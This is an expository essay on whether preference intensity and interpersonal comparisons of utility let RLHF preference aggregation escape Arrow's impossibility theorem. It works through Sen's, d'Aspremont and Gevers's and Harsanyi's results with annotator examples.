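# Preference intensity and comparisons between people as ways around Arrow's theorem in AI feedback

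## How human feedback is combined, and what Arrow's theorem says about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Because these people disagree with one another, RLHF raises a problem from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s, shows that no procedure for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Some authors have concluded from the theorem that AI systems cannot learn fairly from people who disagree. A common reply is that the theorem covers only rankings, and that using information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another avoids it.

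### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that can already produce fluent text. The developer collects prompts, has the model write two or more responses to each, and asks annotators which is better. Usually, an annotator picks one response from a pair, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The label records which response the annotator chose, but not how much better it was. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

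The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical score. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the gap between two responses' scores to predict the probability that an annotator will pick the higher-scoring one. The developer looks for the scores whose predictions best match the recorded choices. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody compared, since the language model can produce endlessly many. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. If the penalty is weak, even a small gap in scores can shift a lot of probability from one response to another.

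If annotators want the same thing and differ only because of lapses in attention, combining their feedback works like averaging repeated measurements. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume one true reward function, which people's judgments reflect apart from noise. But suppose that 100 annotators compare two replies to a request for a joke about religion, one that tells the joke and one that politely declines, and 60 prefer the refusal. On the standard assumption, the other 40 made a mistake. If they instead hold a different view of such jokes, there is no common opinion to estimate, and the fitted scores determine how much the view of the 60 counts against that of the 40, whether or not the developer has thought about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*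 (2026) similarly describes a reward model trained on pooled labels as optimizing an implicit aggregation rule. Some developers apply a different rule before fitting, by replacing the split on each pair with the majority's choice.

### A majority cycle, and Arrow's conditions

Majority voting is the obvious rule to try, but it can fail with only three people. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and start a business. Response A encourages the plan, response B lays out the risks without taking sides, and response C advises against it. Three annotators rank the responses as follows.

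| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no response beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

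No reward model can reproduce the three majority verdicts, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If every annotator judges every pair and the model can assign any scores, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. The model then predicts an even split on each pair, although the annotators split two to one.

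Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He listed conditions that a good one should meet and looked for procedures that met them. In the now standard form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, with annotators in place of voters, the conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure yields a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. With three responses and ties allowed, each annotator has 13 possible rankings, so three annotators can produce 2,197 combinations.
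- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking. It relates every pair of responses, possibly by a tie, and it never runs in a circle.
- Pareto: if every annotator strictly prefers one response to another, the social ranking agrees.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the social ranking of two responses depends only on how annotators rank those two. If two combinations of rankings match, annotator by annotator, on A against B, the procedure must order A and B the same way in both.
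- No dictator: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every case, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives no procedure meets all five.

IIA is the least intuitive of these, but an example from the encyclopedia makes it clearer. Under Borda counting with four options, an option gets four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. Now the first voter moves B from second place to last. Every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but B falls to 9 points and A wins, so Borda counting violates IIA. It is also open to manipulation, since a voter who likes A best has a reason to put B last whatever they really think of it.

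Conitzer and colleagues summarize the literature after Arrow as showing that, generally, procedures for combining rankings must weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. Reward models score responses with numbers, which can always be ranked, so the scores cannot form a cycle. The condition that reward models violate is instead IIA, since Halpern and colleagues show that an idealized Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses as a form of Borda counting does.

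### Mishra's argument

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He assumes that the annotators are representative of the users, which sets aside the question of who is hired to label data. Each annotator *i* has a reward function *r*ᵢ, which assigns a number to every step of a conversation, and prefers the conversation with the higher total. Mishra converts each reward function into the ranking it induces and defines the aggregation rule as a function of the list of rankings. By Arrow's theorem, if the rule satisfies Pareto, IIA and transitivity, one annotator is a dictator. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every annotator equally. He recommends that developers disclose the rule they use and build systems for particular groups of users.

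His phrase "no unique voting rule" misdescribes the theorem. Arrow showed that no rule meets all the conditions, not that several do and nothing singles one out. Giving up a condition makes many rules available, and these rules can disagree, as Conitzer and colleagues illustrate with 23 voters and three options. Borda counting ranks the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle and ranks them B, C, A. Arrow's theorem does not show that there is no good way to choose among these rules. A developer with reasons to care more about one property than another may well be able to defend a single rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, take the theorem more constructively, as a sign that different rules satisfy different sets of conditions, and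 they design training objectives to match several of them.

Mishra's own illustration is a better example of Arrow's problem than he makes of it. In his table, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. This is a majority cycle, with 55% preferring output 1 to output 2, 75% preferring 2 to 3, and 70% preferring 3 to 1. Output 2 has the most first places, and output 1 wins if output 3 drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choice. (Mishra's text has the two winners the wrong way round.)

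The differences between elections and RLHF do little to avoid Arrow's theorem. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) notes that an election has a fixed slate and voters who can rank all of it, whereas in RLHF the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the goal is to score responses that nobody has seen. But scores still imply a ranking, and incomplete data make the task harder. If no procedure meets Arrow's conditions for three fixed responses with complete rankings, none will meet them with more responses and most of the rankings missing. The paper is right, however, to warn against the naive conclusion that direct public input is untenable, because which conditions matter depends on the decision at hand.

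*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, applies a theorem about strategic voting, related to Arrow's, to preference aggregation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this theorem in the 1970s. If a developer takes a majority vote on each comparison, an annotator who knows this can misreport their preferences to shift the outcome.

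### Individual rights, a separate impossibility

Mishra also claims that aligning a model with everyone is impossible, relying on a different theorem, which the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen starts from the idea that some choices should be left to the individual. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. His condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have at least one pair of options where their own preference decides society's ranking. Sen showed that no rule can satisfy this condition together with Pareto and unrestricted domain.

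His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content, and two people, whom Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business, so his preference decides and "nobody" ranks above "Prude reads". Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is likewise Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads", which makes the ranking circular.

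This derivation does not use strength of preference. The same three judgments follow from any utilities that fit Prude's and Lewd's rankings, on any common scale. Adding up the utilities does give a consistent ranking, but only by overriding one man's say over his own reading, which violates the rights condition. Sen's theorem therefore still holds with the extra information, so the argument against Mishra's first claim does not refute his second.

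It has other weaknesses. His AI version of the example has two annotators and three statements about a political party, but as printed it contains no conflict, because both annotators rank the neutral statement above the one that calls the party fascist. He also infers that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen proved only that no rule can guarantee both rights and Pareto for every possible set of preferences. In the original example, the conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. No such conflict arises if a student wants a classroom chatbot to avoid certain language with her and nobody in the class minds what the others see.

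### The cardinal reply

The reply to Mishra's use of Arrow disputes the step from reward functions to rankings. To illustrate the terms it uses, suppose Ana and Ben are choosing dinner. Ana ranks Thai food first, pizza second and burgers third, while Ben ranks pizza above Thai. These rankings are ordinal information, which concerns only the order of a person's preferences. Suppose also that Ana's preference for Thai over pizza is eight times as strong as her preference for pizza over burgers. That is cardinal information, which concerns the relative sizes of the differences within one person's preferences. How strongly she prefers Thai to pizza is her preference intensity. The claim that she wants Thai over pizza more than Ben wants pizza over Thai is an interpersonal comparison, because it relates her preferences to his.

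Arrow left out everything except the ordinal information, and he did so deliberately. In his view it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, so a procedure could make no meaningful use of intensities even if someone managed to measure them. The cardinal reply holds that this exclusion produces the impossibility. Take the three annotators who disagreed about the business plan, and suppose that their utilities, on a common scale, are these:

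| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 11 |

The rankings and the majority cycle are the same as before, but the totals put B first, then A, then C. B has a higher total than A because the majority who prefer A do so only mildly, while annotator 2 strongly prefers B. Ranking responses by total utility works for any utilities and always gives a complete and transitive order. It respects unanimity and has no dictator, since other people's preferences can outweigh any one person's if they are strong enough. It also meets a natural counterpart of IIA, because the totals for A and B depend only on people's utilities for A and B. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this procedure because it uses more information than rankings.

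The reply looks especially strong for RLHF, which uses numbers from the start. Mishra gives every annotator a reward function and then discards its magnitudes. Reward models produce scores, and the final stage of training responds to the size of the gaps between them. A defender can say that the restriction to rankings made sense for paper ballots but not for a system that uses real-valued rewards. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting cardinal feedback in alignment.

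However, the totals in the table are meaningful only if the annotators' numbers are on a common scale. If we divide all of annotator 2's numbers by ten, they still represent the same preferences, including the relative sizes of the gaps, but the totals become 12 for A, 10 for B and 10.1 for C, and B drops from first place to last. Early advocates of the reply saw this difficulty. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), an article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, holds that cardinal utility can solve the paradox of social choice, but adds that knowing people's intensities helps little without a way to compare them between people. Sen had already proved a theorem to that effect.

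## Which facts about preferences avoid Arrow's result

Sen's theorem concerns rules that use more information than rankings. Sen set out a framework for such rules in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) traces the subject's growth over the following decade to that book. In the framework, each person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, and a rule turns everyone's utility functions into one social ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. IIA now requires that if no person's utility for A or for B differs between two situations, the rule must rank A against B the same way in both.

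Some features of these numbers are facts about people, while others come only from the choice of scale. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as warm" depends on the scale and "warmer" does not. An invariance condition specifies which changes to the utilities carry no information, and it requires the rule to return the same social ranking before and after any such change. The more changes the condition covers, the less information about the utilities the rule can use.

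D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compare six invariance conditions. Five of them matter most here. Writing *u*ᵢ for person *i*'s utilities, the changes that carry no information are:

- Ordinal information without comparison: *u*ᵢ may become φᵢ(*u*ᵢ), where φᵢ is any increasing function and can differ from person to person. Only each person's ranking survives, which is Arrow's case.
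- Cardinal information without comparison: *u*ᵢ may become *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is positive and both numbers can differ from person to person. The relative sizes of the gaps within each person's utilities survive.
- Unit comparability: *u*ᵢ may become *au*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with one positive *a* for everyone and a separate *b*ᵢ for each person. Comparisons between one person's gain and another's loss survive.
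- Level comparability: *u*ᵢ may become φ(*u*ᵢ), with one increasing function for everyone. Comparisons of who is better off survive, but not by how much.
- Full comparability: *u*ᵢ may become *au*ᵢ + *b*, with the same two numbers for everyone. Comparisons of both gains and levels survive.

Ana's dinner preferences show the difference between the first two. Her utility is 9 for Thai food, 1 for pizza and 0 for burgers, so the gap between Thai food and pizza is eight times the gap between pizza and burgers. Doubling these numbers and adding 5 gives 23, 7 and 5, and the gaps are still eight to one. Taking square roots of the original numbers gives 3, 1 and 0, which keeps her ranking but changes the gaps to two to one. Taking square roots is therefore harmless only if order is all that matters.

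In the business-plan example, dividing annotator 2's utilities by ten moved response B from first place to last. When each person has a separate scale, this division is a permitted change, so it should not affect the ranking. Adding up utilities therefore violates the invariance condition for cardinal information without comparison. Sen showed that every other rule without a dictator violates either this condition or one of Arrow's.

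### Why intensities without comparison do not help

Sen proved that with three or more options and a separate cardinal scale for each person, no rule can satisfy the utility versions of unrestricted domain, Pareto, IIA and no dictator. The proof shows that IIA prevents the rule from using the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so the rule can use only rankings and Arrow's theorem applies again.

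In the business-plan example, annotators 1 and 3 mildly prefer A to B, and annotator 2 strongly prefers B to A. In a second, hypothetical case, annotators 1 and 3 strongly prefer A to B, and annotator 2 barely prefers B to A. Someone who thinks intensity should count would want B ranked above A in the first case and A above B in the second. Each cell below gives the utilities for A, B and C in that order.

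| | First case | *a*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ | First case, rescaled | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10, 9, 0 | 10 | −90 | 10, 0, −90 | 10, 0, 5 |
| Annotator 2 | 0, 10, 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4, 5, 4.1 | 4, 5, 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 2, 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 10, 0, 50 | 10, 0, 2 |

Multiplying annotator 1's utilities by 10 widens the gap between A and B from 1 to 10, and subtracting 90 then gives A and B their values in the second case, 10 and 0. Applying the same change to C preserves the relative gaps, so annotator 1's gap between B and C is still nine times the gap between A and B. The other two annotators' utilities work the same way.

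The rescaled case contains the same information as the first case, so by invariance the rule must give both the same ranking. Each person's utilities for A and B are the same in the rescaled case and the second case, so by IIA the rule must rank A against B the same way in both, whatever the utilities for C. The rule must therefore rank A against B the same way in the first and second cases, even though the strong preferences favor A in one and B in the other.

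The argument works for any numbers. Suppose that annotator *i*'s utilities for A and B are *p* and *q* in one case and *p*′ and *q*′ in another, in the same order. Set

*a*ᵢ = (*p*′ − *q*′) / (*p* − *q*) and *b*ᵢ = *p*′ − *a*ᵢ*p*.

Because the order is the same, *a*ᵢ is positive, and the change turns *p* into *p*′ and *q* into *q*′. (An annotator who is indifferent in both cases needs only a shift.) So whenever each annotator orders A and B the same way in two cases, the rule must also order them the same way in both, which is Arrow's original IIA. This holds for every pair, so the social ranking depends only on individual rankings, and by Arrow's theorem one annotator is a dictator. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives essentially these formulas.

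As Roberts explains, comparing the sizes of Ana's preference gaps requires at least three options. If only Thai food and pizza may count, she has just one gap and nothing to compare it with.

D'Aspremont and Gevers, extending an argument by J. H. Blau, show that with four or more options, relaxing IIA to let the ranking of any three options depend on people's utilities for all three changes nothing. Suppose two cases match on everyone's utilities for A and B but differ on C and D. A third case can copy the utilities for A, B and C from the first and those for A, B and D from the second. Under the relaxed condition, the third case must rank A and B as the first does, because the two match on A, B and C. It must also rank them as the second does, because those two match on A, B and D. The first two cases therefore rank A and B the same way, as the original IIA requires.

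A separate impossibility result applies when society's preferences have magnitudes too. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's result would still hold if individuals and society all had von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which measure how strongly people prefer one option to another by the gambles they would accept. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture using a continuity condition, roughly that tiny changes in people's utilities never cause a jump in society's, and showed that it fails without that condition. Their independence condition allows intensities to count, since it requires society's relative gaps within a set of options to depend only on each person's relative gaps within that set. Keeney, in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, also started from von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities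 and axioms modeled on Arrow's, but obtained a group utility function. His function explicitly requires interpersonal comparisons, and he suggests who should make them.

Intensities can also have an effect if one gives up IIA and uses the other options to set each person's scale. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Borda counting uses ranks in a similar way. Roberts suggests that it is a reasonable guess for a utilitarian who knows only rankings, since any gap between neighboring ranks is as likely as another to be the larger one. Many social choice theorists conclude that interpersonal comparisons are optional for anyone willing to drop IIA. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) disagrees in part, arguing that these methods still compare people, because Borda counting treats a step in one person's ranking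 as equal to a step in another's, and the 0-to-1 method treats the same fraction of each person's range as equal.

### Comparing gains: the utilitarian sum

Under unit comparability, if one annotator's utilities double, everyone's must. Each person's numbers can still move up or down separately. It is now meaningful to say that annotator 2 gains ten times as much from having B instead of A as annotator 1 loses. Adding up utilities is consistent with this condition, because the separate shifts cancel when one total is subtracted from another:

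Σ(*au*ᵢ(A) + *b*ᵢ) − Σ(*au*ᵢ(B) + *b*ᵢ) = *a*[Σ*u*ᵢ(A) − Σ*u*ᵢ(B)].

Since *a* is positive, whichever response had the larger total still has it.

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the sum is the only acceptable rule here if one adds anonymity and strong Pareto to IIA. Anonymity means that swapping people's utility functions leaves the social ranking unchanged. Strong Pareto means that one option ranks above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that the two tie if everyone is indifferent between them.

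The main step of the proof is to show that two options with equal totals must tie. Suppose a fourth response, D, sets out the case for and against starting the business and gives the three annotators utilities of 3, 4 and 5. Response A gives them 10, 0 and 2, so both total 12. IIA and strong Pareto together imply that the ranking can depend only on these lists of utilities, not on which response each list belongs to. Anonymity means that sorting a list doesn't change the ranking, so we can compare (0, 2, 10) with (3, 4, 5). Invariance means that subtracting the same number from the same position in both lists doesn't change it either. Subtracting the smaller number in each position from both lists leaves (0, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 0). Sorting and subtracting again leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0), which are the same list in a different order, so A and D tie. If D gave annotator 3 a utility of 6 instead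 of 5, strong Pareto would rank it above the old D, and therefore above A.

Roberts notes that without anonymity, the permitted rules are weighted sums, in which some people's utilities can count for more than others'. Unit comparability makes equal weighting meaningful, but the reason for choosing equal weights is anonymity, which is a judgment about fairness.

Computing the sum also requires more than a ranking of gains and losses. Suppose a developer knows only that annotator 2 gains more from B over A than either of the others loses. If the gain is 10, B has the higher total when the losses are 1 and 2, but A does when they are 6 and 7. Roberts proves that a rule that uses only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options being compared must count exactly two people, with equal weight, and ignore everyone else. Comparisons with other options can determine the sizes of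 the gains and losses. For example, if annotator 3's loss exactly matched a gain that annotator 1 would get from some other response, the two would serve as a common measure. Sen's version of IIA takes the utility numbers as given, but Roberts points out that establishing those numbers may already require looking at supposedly irrelevant options.

### Comparing levels: maximin and leximin

Level comparability uses no information about intensity. It assumes that applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities preserves all the meaningful information in them. We can then say that annotator 2 is worse off with response A than annotator 3 is, but not by how much. We also can't say how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another.

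This is enough for maximin, which ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off under each. The original three responses tie under maximin because each gives somebody 0. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The second-lowest utilities are 2 for A, 9 for B and 1 for C, so leximin ranks B first, then A, then C. Response D ranks first under both rules because its lowest utility is 3, even though its total of 12 is well below B's 19.

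Taking the square root of every utility leaves the maximin and leximin rankings unchanged, but it can change a ranking by totals. A and D, which tied at 12, now total about 4.6 and 6.0. So level comparability alone is not enough for the utilitarian sum. Unit comparability alone is not enough for leximin either. It allows adding 100 to all of annotator 2's utilities, but annotator 2 is then no longer the worst off under A, and A moves above B.

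A rule that uses only utility levels cannot take into account how much each person gains or loses. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 0 and 100, another gives them 1 and 2, and everyone else is indifferent. If the rule chooses the second option, the worse-off person gains 1 and the better-off person loses 98. But an increasing function can turn 0, 1, 2 and 100 into 0, 98, 99 and 100, and then the worse-off person gains 98 and the better-off person loses 1. The rule must decide both conflicts the same way because the order of the levels is the same. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if such a rule also satisfies IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability (people who are indifferent among all the options do not affect the ranking), then either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind or the better-off person does. If we rule out always favoring the better-off,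 only leximin remains.

Preference intensity is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding Arrow's theorem. If each person's intensities are measured on a separate cardinal scale, Arrow's conditions still imply a dictator. Baccelli quotes Sen on this point: "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". Maximin, meanwhile, satisfies Arrow's conditions without using intensities. Restoring the magnitudes that Mishra discards therefore answers his argument only if the annotators' rewards are also put on a common scale.

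With full comparability, both the sum of utilities and leximin are available. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that covers this case for three or more people. Any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a weak condition against favoring the better-off must either be leximin or follow total utility whenever the totals differ.

Dropping separability allows compromise rules, such as adding the lowest utility to the total. For two people, this rule gives (10, 10), (8, 14), (9, 12) and (6, 18) the same score of 30. Roberts uses these four pairs to show a limit on every rule of this type. If a rule ranks the first two equally, scaling and shifting everyone's utilities together forces it to rank all four equally. It therefore cannot penalize large inequalities proportionally more than small ones. Comparability can also be partial, with some gains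 comparable between people and others not.

### A meaningful zero: the product of utilities

One more kind of information avoids the impossibility without a common unit. Suppose each person's utilities have a meaningful zero, such as the value to that person of getting no answer at all, but the unit is still arbitrary and separate for each person. The permitted change is then *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, with no *b*ᵢ. If all utilities are positive, a rule can rank options by multiplying people's utilities together.

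Suppose response E gives three annotators utilities of 2, 10 and 2, while response F gives them 4, 3 and 4. E has the higher total, 14 to 11, but F has the higher product, 48 to 40. Dividing annotator 2's utilities by ten reverses the order of the totals, which become 5 for E and 8.3 for F. The products become 4 and 4.8, so F still has the higher product. Rescaling one person's utilities multiplies every option's product by the same number, so it cannot change the order of the products.

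Sen's proof fails here because it requires two adjustable numbers per person, *a*ᵢ to scale the utilities and *b*ᵢ to shift them. With only *a*ᵢ, utilities of 2 and 4 can become 3 and 6 but never 3 and 4. The ratio between a person's utilities for two options is therefore meaningful, and can be calculated without a third option. These ratios can also be compared between people. For example, F is worth twice as much as E to annotator 1, but only three-tenths as much to annotator 2. Baccelli takes this as further evidence that acceptable rules depend on comparing something between people, even when nobody has assumed a common unit. He adds that, under further technical restrictions, all the permitted rules are products in which each person's utility may have its own positive exponent, and that anonymity makes these exponents equal.

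The restriction to positive utilities matters because it gives up part of Arrow's unrestricted domain. Without it, a single zero makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does, so the first three business-plan responses would all tie. Negative utilities can even reverse the ranking. If one option gives two people −3 each and another gives them −1 each, the products are 9 and 1, so the rule prefers the option that is worse for both. Baccelli considers the restriction fairly innocuous, since people can still disagree in almost any way. It is harder to accept for chatbot answers, because a false or insulting answer can be worse than none. Adding a constant to make every utility positive does not solve the problem, since the result depends on the constant. Adding 10 to every utility for E and F, for example, changes the products to 2,880 and 2,548, which moves E ahead of F.

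A zero that is the same for everyone, but could be anywhere, adds no information. This is the sixth of d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions, under which *u*ᵢ may become *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*, and they prove it equivalent to cardinal information without comparison. For example, with two people, we can add 1 to both people's utilities, double the second person's, subtract 1 from both, and halve the second person's. Each step is permitted, but together they leave the first person's utilities unchanged and raise the second person's by one half, so the two people's zeros no longer match.

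Blackorby and Bossert show that a fixed zero together with a common unit also permits rules that add up powers of utility, such as the sum of square roots when utilities are positive. The square-root rule gives extra weight to gains for people with low utility but, unlike leximin, does not give them absolute priority.

The following table assumes that the rule must also satisfy IIA, Pareto and no dictator.

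| Information about preferences | Change that carries no information | Permitted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Order only, no comparison | φᵢ(*u*ᵢ) | None |
| Relative gaps, no comparison | *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ | None |
| Unit comparability | *au*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ | Weighted sums; with anonymity, the plain sum |
| Level comparability | φ(*u*ᵢ) | Maximin, leximin and others that use only levels |
| Full comparability | *au*ᵢ + *b* | The sum, maximin, leximin and some compromises, such as total plus lowest utility |
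| A fixed zero for each person, separate units, positive utilities | *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ | The product, with or without exponents |
| A fixed zero and a common unit, positive utilities | *au*ᵢ | All of the above, and sums of powers such as square roots |

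## Harsanyi's theorem and its undetermined weights

Adding up people's utilities makes sense only if their gains and losses are measured in the same unit. But in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) derived a sum of utilities from premises that include no such unit. Alignment researchers now cite his theorem as a reason to aim for total or average utility. The theorem shows that a certain kind of social observer must add up utilities, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get.

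### Measuring utility with gambles

Harsanyi's premises concern lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose Ana prefers Thai food to pizza and pizza to burgers. She can have pizza for certain or take a gamble that gives her Thai food with probability *p* and burgers otherwise. She gambles if *p* is near 1, takes the pizza if *p* is near 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 1/9, and we set Thai food at 9 and burgers at 0, then pizza must be worth 1/9 × 9 + 8/9 × 0 = 1.

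John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms. The axioms require that the person can rank any two lotteries and that the ranking is transitive. Continuity rules out sudden jumps as probabilities change, which is why Ana has a point of indifference. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when a coin flip might replace either with the same third lottery. Someone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by probability.

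Any two such utility functions for the same person differ only by a positive affine transformation, *au* + *b* where *a* > 0 (*Measure of Morality*, 2025). The gambles therefore give cardinal information about Ana's utilities but no information about how they compare with Ben's.

Language models fit this framework well. A model usually samples its responses, so its policy, meaning the probability it gives each response to a prompt, is a lottery. The final stage of RLHF already rates policies by their expected score. The usual feedback fits less well, because annotators compare two finished responses rather than lotteries, such as response B for certain against a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

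### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi imagines a social observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. In AI, the observer could be a developer choosing a policy. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gives the premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

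The observer's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, since an observer who always wants the opposite of what one person wants would satisfy it. If the observer must also follow unanimous preferences, we can choose weights that are zero or more, and under strong Pareto we can choose weights that are all positive.

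Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied sound ones. The main idea is geometric. Suppose that, given the request for a joke about religion, response A tells the joke, B tells a gentler one and C politely declines. Annotator 1's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and annotator 2's are 0, 0.7 and 1. Each response is a point on a graph, with annotator 1's utility on one axis and annotator 2's on the other. Lotteries over the responses fill the triangle with these points as corners. For example, a coin flip between A and C lies halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5).

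By Pareto indifference, the observer must be indifferent between any two lotteries at the same point, so social utility depends only on the point. Because the observer also satisfies the expected-utility axioms, social utility halfway between two points must be halfway between its values at those points, and the same holds for other mixtures. Social utility therefore changes at a constant rate as each person's utility rises, and these rates are the weights. An observer who ranked lotteries by the product of people's expected utilities would violate independence, because the product is 0 at A and at C but 0.25 at the coin flip between them, where it would have to be 0.

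Here the premises prevent the observer from ranking B last. Both annotators prefer B to the coin flip between A and C, which gives each of them an expected utility of only 0.5. An observer who follows unanimous preferences must also prefer B to the coin flip. An expected-utility maximizer must rank the coin flip at least as high as the worse of A and C, so the observer must rank B above at least one of them.

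### Why "equal weights" has no fixed meaning

Any of the three responses can still come first. If annotator 2's weight is 1, C wins when annotator 1's weight is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and 1.75, and A wins above 1.75. A developer who wants to be fair might weight both annotators equally, but the result would still depend on the units of each annotator's utility scale.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
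| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Total with annotator 1's utilities multiplied by ten | 10 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Total with annotator 2's utilities multiplied by ten | 1 | 7.6 | 10 |

Each total gives the annotators equal weight, and the annotators would make the same choices between lotteries in all three cases. But B wins in the first case, A in the second and C in the third.

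If we multiply annotator 1's utilities by ten, we have to divide annotator 1's weight by ten to keep the social ranking the same. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 with a weight of 0.1 contribute exactly what 1, 0.6 and 0 contributed with a weight of 1. Rescaling can also make any positive weights equal. If the weights are 3 and 1, we can triple annotator 1's utilities and divide annotator 1's weight by three, which makes both weights 1 without changing the social ranking. Mongin therefore rejects arguments that reach equal weights by rescaling, since Harsanyi's premises do not determine which rescaling to use.

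Harsanyi maintained that the theorem does not depend on interpersonal comparisons being possible. The philosopher John Broome, whose argument Mongin discusses, argues that the premise that the observer can rank every pair of lotteries already assumes such comparisons. Annotator 1 prefers A to C and annotator 2 prefers C to A, so an observer who ranks A and C has already weighed one person's gain against the other's loss. Mongin agrees that the premises contain this assumption but doubts that it belongs to any single one. On this reading, the theorem assumes that the observer compares people somehow and shows that the comparisons must take the form of a weighted sum.

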